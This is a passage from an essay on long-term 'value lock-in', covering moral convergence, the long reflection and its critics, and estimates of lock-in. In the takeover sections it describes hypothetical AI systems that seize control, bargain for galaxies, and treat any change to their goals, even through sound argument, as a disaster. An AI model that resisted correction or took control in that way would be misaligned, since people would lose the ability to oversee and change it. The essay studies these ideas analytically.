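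The same calculation applies to any desire that more money can always help to satisfy. *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026) gives the examples of building endless temples to a favoured god and collecting cosmic resources the way other people collect stamps. Great wealth also hasn't yet made most people very generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

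Another argument for convergence doesn't require any moral truth. Finnveden and colleagues mention evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents who reason alike have grounds to cooperate even if they can never communicate. Suppose one distant civilisation wants art and another wants knowledge. Each can produce 10 units of what it wants, or run a mixed project that produces 7 units of both. (The numbers are invented.)

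| Choices | Total art | Total knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes only what it wants | 10 | 10 |
| Both run mixed projects | 14 | 14 |
| The art lovers make only art, the others run a mixed project | 17 | 7 |

If the two civilisations reason in nearly the same way, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. The art lovers should then expect a total of 14 units of art if they run the mixed project and 10 if they don't, so they run it, and the knowledge lovers do the same. In a universe with many such civilisations, all of them might adopt roughly the same compromise whatever they originally valued.

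Critics can object that a choice in one place doesn't *cause* the choice in the other, so the art lovers would always get more art by making only art. The argument therefore depends on a disputed theory of rational choice. It also requires each civilisation to guess the values of beings it has never met.

### Refusing to reflect

Arguments cannot lead agents to converge if the agents refuse to consider them. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes rulers who foresee that a moral argument would change their minds. They could arrange never to hear it, or commit their resources in advance so that changing their minds would make no difference. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that people may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs, and that a religious zealot could then choose to be permanently certain of his faith.

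Finnveden and colleagues accept that if philosophical reflection led to one set of values, their claim that many values could be stable would apply only to institutions that refused some kinds of inquiry. They hope few institutions would refuse inquiry in this way.

An AI that had taken over might well be unmoved by moral arguments. By Omohundro's reasoning, an AI that wanted paperclips would consider the loss of that goal a disaster, whether the cause was a software fault or a sound moral argument. Many people, by contrast, want to do what is right without being sure what that is. An AI might pick up the same wish from human writing, and it would then have a reason to consider moral arguments. But if training had given it some unrelated goal, it would have no obvious reason to care about moral truth. The argument that different starting values would converge is therefore weaker if an AI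 takes over than if thoughtful people stay in charge.

### Whether a ruler would choose lock-in

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with power, so most rulers have a reason to keep it. MacAskill adds that giving it up could seem morally reckless. A liberal government might fear that fascists would eventually take over, and a fascist one might fear that liberals or communists would. Rulers have often tried to eliminate rival values. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

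Advanced technology would strengthen these motives. A ruler who could live indefinitely would want a lasting regime out of self-interest. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a very rich society could also pay for stability without making anyone poor. If spending 1% of output on security raised the regime's chance of lasting from 50% to 90%, a ruler who cared equally about every future century could expect to achieve 78% more in total.

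But these are mostly reasons to keep power, and a ruler can keep power without fixing its values. Suppose a ruler is 60% confident in its moral view and expects a century of reflection to reveal the right one. Locking in its current view gives it a 60% chance of being right, while waiting will give it the right answer unless it loses power first, so waiting is better as long as the risk of losing power is below 40%. A ruler that was 99% confident would wait only if the risk were below 1%. Overconfident rulers would therefore tend to lock in their values sooner.

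This reasoning applies only to a ruler that wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people are attached to particular things they like, including their own power. MacAskill also expects people likely to become dictators to be unusually prone to sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. An AI with a simple fixed goal would have no moral uncertainty to resolve.

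Some goals can be satisfied with few resources. An AI that only wanted people on Earth to revere a religion would have no direct use for other galaxies, and might let others have them in exchange for being left alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar bargain between people who want a pleasant society of a familiar kind and people who want as much total wellbeing as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted.

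Such bargains would make the outcome depend less on who was strongest at the start. They would work less well between two groups that both wanted as many resources as possible. Threats could also make them worse than no bargain at all. If one group cared about animals and another didn't, the second could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless the first gave up some of its territory. A sole ruler would have nobody it needed to bargain with. Even a ruler whose goals needed few resources might settle distant galaxies to prevent rivals from growing there, as Armstrong and Sandberg suggested.

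Finally, a ruler might value openness to change for its own sake. A society that wants to avoid lock-in has to keep deciding against it, because a single decision in favor may be final. People who want the future to stay open therefore have a reason to make that openness permanent.

### Locking in openness

In a footnote to *The Precipice*, Ord suggests a principle of locking in only the minimisation of lock-in. MacAskill calls the problem the "lock-in paradox". In passages of his book quoted by Overcoming Bias, he argues that society must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, because without any rules the most militarily successful ideologies would try to suppress all others. He favours free speech, political experiments and perhaps international limits on any one country's population, similar to the laws that stop one company from dominating a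 market.

The most ambitious version is the long reflection. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then work out what it wants, and only then pursue it. In the passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, he imagines people taking their time to decide which possible future would best fulfil human potential. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critique, quotes MacAskill describing tens of thousands of years in which people would have vast intelligence available but would not really start moving to the stars. Suggested lengths range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years MacAskill once mentioned.

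Waiting would mean losing very little territory if nobody else left first, but throughout the wait someone would have to stop every impatient group from leaving.

Hanson (2021), *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects mainly to that enforcement, because a central power strong enough to protect a long reflection could itself become permanently dominant. People would also get used to a static world of moral debate, he argues, and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going, perhaps forever. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past.

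*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of how protection can do more harm than good, in which new biological weapons create a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5%. If a future with neither extinction nor that government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The government would be the better choice if the extinction risk were above 5%, so the case for a powerful guardian depends on both the size of the danger and the harm the guardian does.

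Another question is who would have the right to set this up. A Crooked Timber post objects that MacAskill's movement has claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. A later post in the same series, *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), says that it isn't enough to promise open-minded and exploratory values while showing little sensitivity to serious disagreement about ends and means. Even a reflection open to every conclusion would need rules about who took part and which arguments counted, and those rules could influence the result.

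MacAskill has since suggested a more gradual approach. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, he imagines the country that leads in AI pausing development for a month. During that month its leaders might decide they needed another, and then several more. A world convention could have one month to write a constitution for life after AGI, and might begin with a temporary one that expired after a year. Each decision would benefit from better advice than the one before, and nobody would have to commit at the start to centuries of waiting.

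Commenters on the post warned that people who want fast progress may oppose even a short pause if its supporters say openly that it could become very long. They also warned that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the previous one, could itself gradually lead to lock-in. This process closely resembles MacAskill's own account of how a regime might turn ten years of power into permanent rule.

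Rules that expire by default would partly address Hanson's worry about vetoes. If extending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group couldn't prolong it indefinitely. But a small group could end it at any time, and that group might be the one most eager to impose its own values. A superintelligent guardian could enforce whichever rule people chose, but only if its makers had given it the goal of keeping the future open, so its starting values would matter as much as a dictator's.

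### What the published estimates measure

MacAskill's estimate that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century is consistent with very different probabilities of lock-in. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100², or 2,500. It falls by a third if events move the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%, which would still leave a lot undecided. But the expected fall would also be a third if there were a one-in-three chance that this century settled the outcome completely and a two-in-three chance that it changed nothing.

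He expects most of the fall in variance to come from events such as people setting up AGI-enforced institutions, power becoming concentrated, and space being settled, rather than from human extinction or disempowerment by AI. On his estimate, AI takeover therefore accounts for less than half of the fall, or less than a sixth of today's variance.

Finnveden and colleagues' figure of at least 20% is the probability that stability for trillions of years is possible, not that anyone would want it or achieve it. *Beyond Existential Risk* says lock-in is reasonably likely to happen this century and at least as likely as extinction, but that estimate includes many kinds of lock-in, such as a division of space among several groups.

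MacAskill also estimated in *What We Owe the Future* that, if humanity survived, the expected value of its future was less than 1% of what it could be. By 2025 he had raised this to between 5% and 10%, partly because people with different values might gain by bargaining with each other. The figure would be close to 100% if he expected nearly all surviving civilisations to converge on the best values.

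In 2021 Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the two weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He gave no probability for it and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He thought the century would be extremely important even without lock-in, because this could be people's last chance to influence the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the detail he said was missing from his treatment of lock-in.
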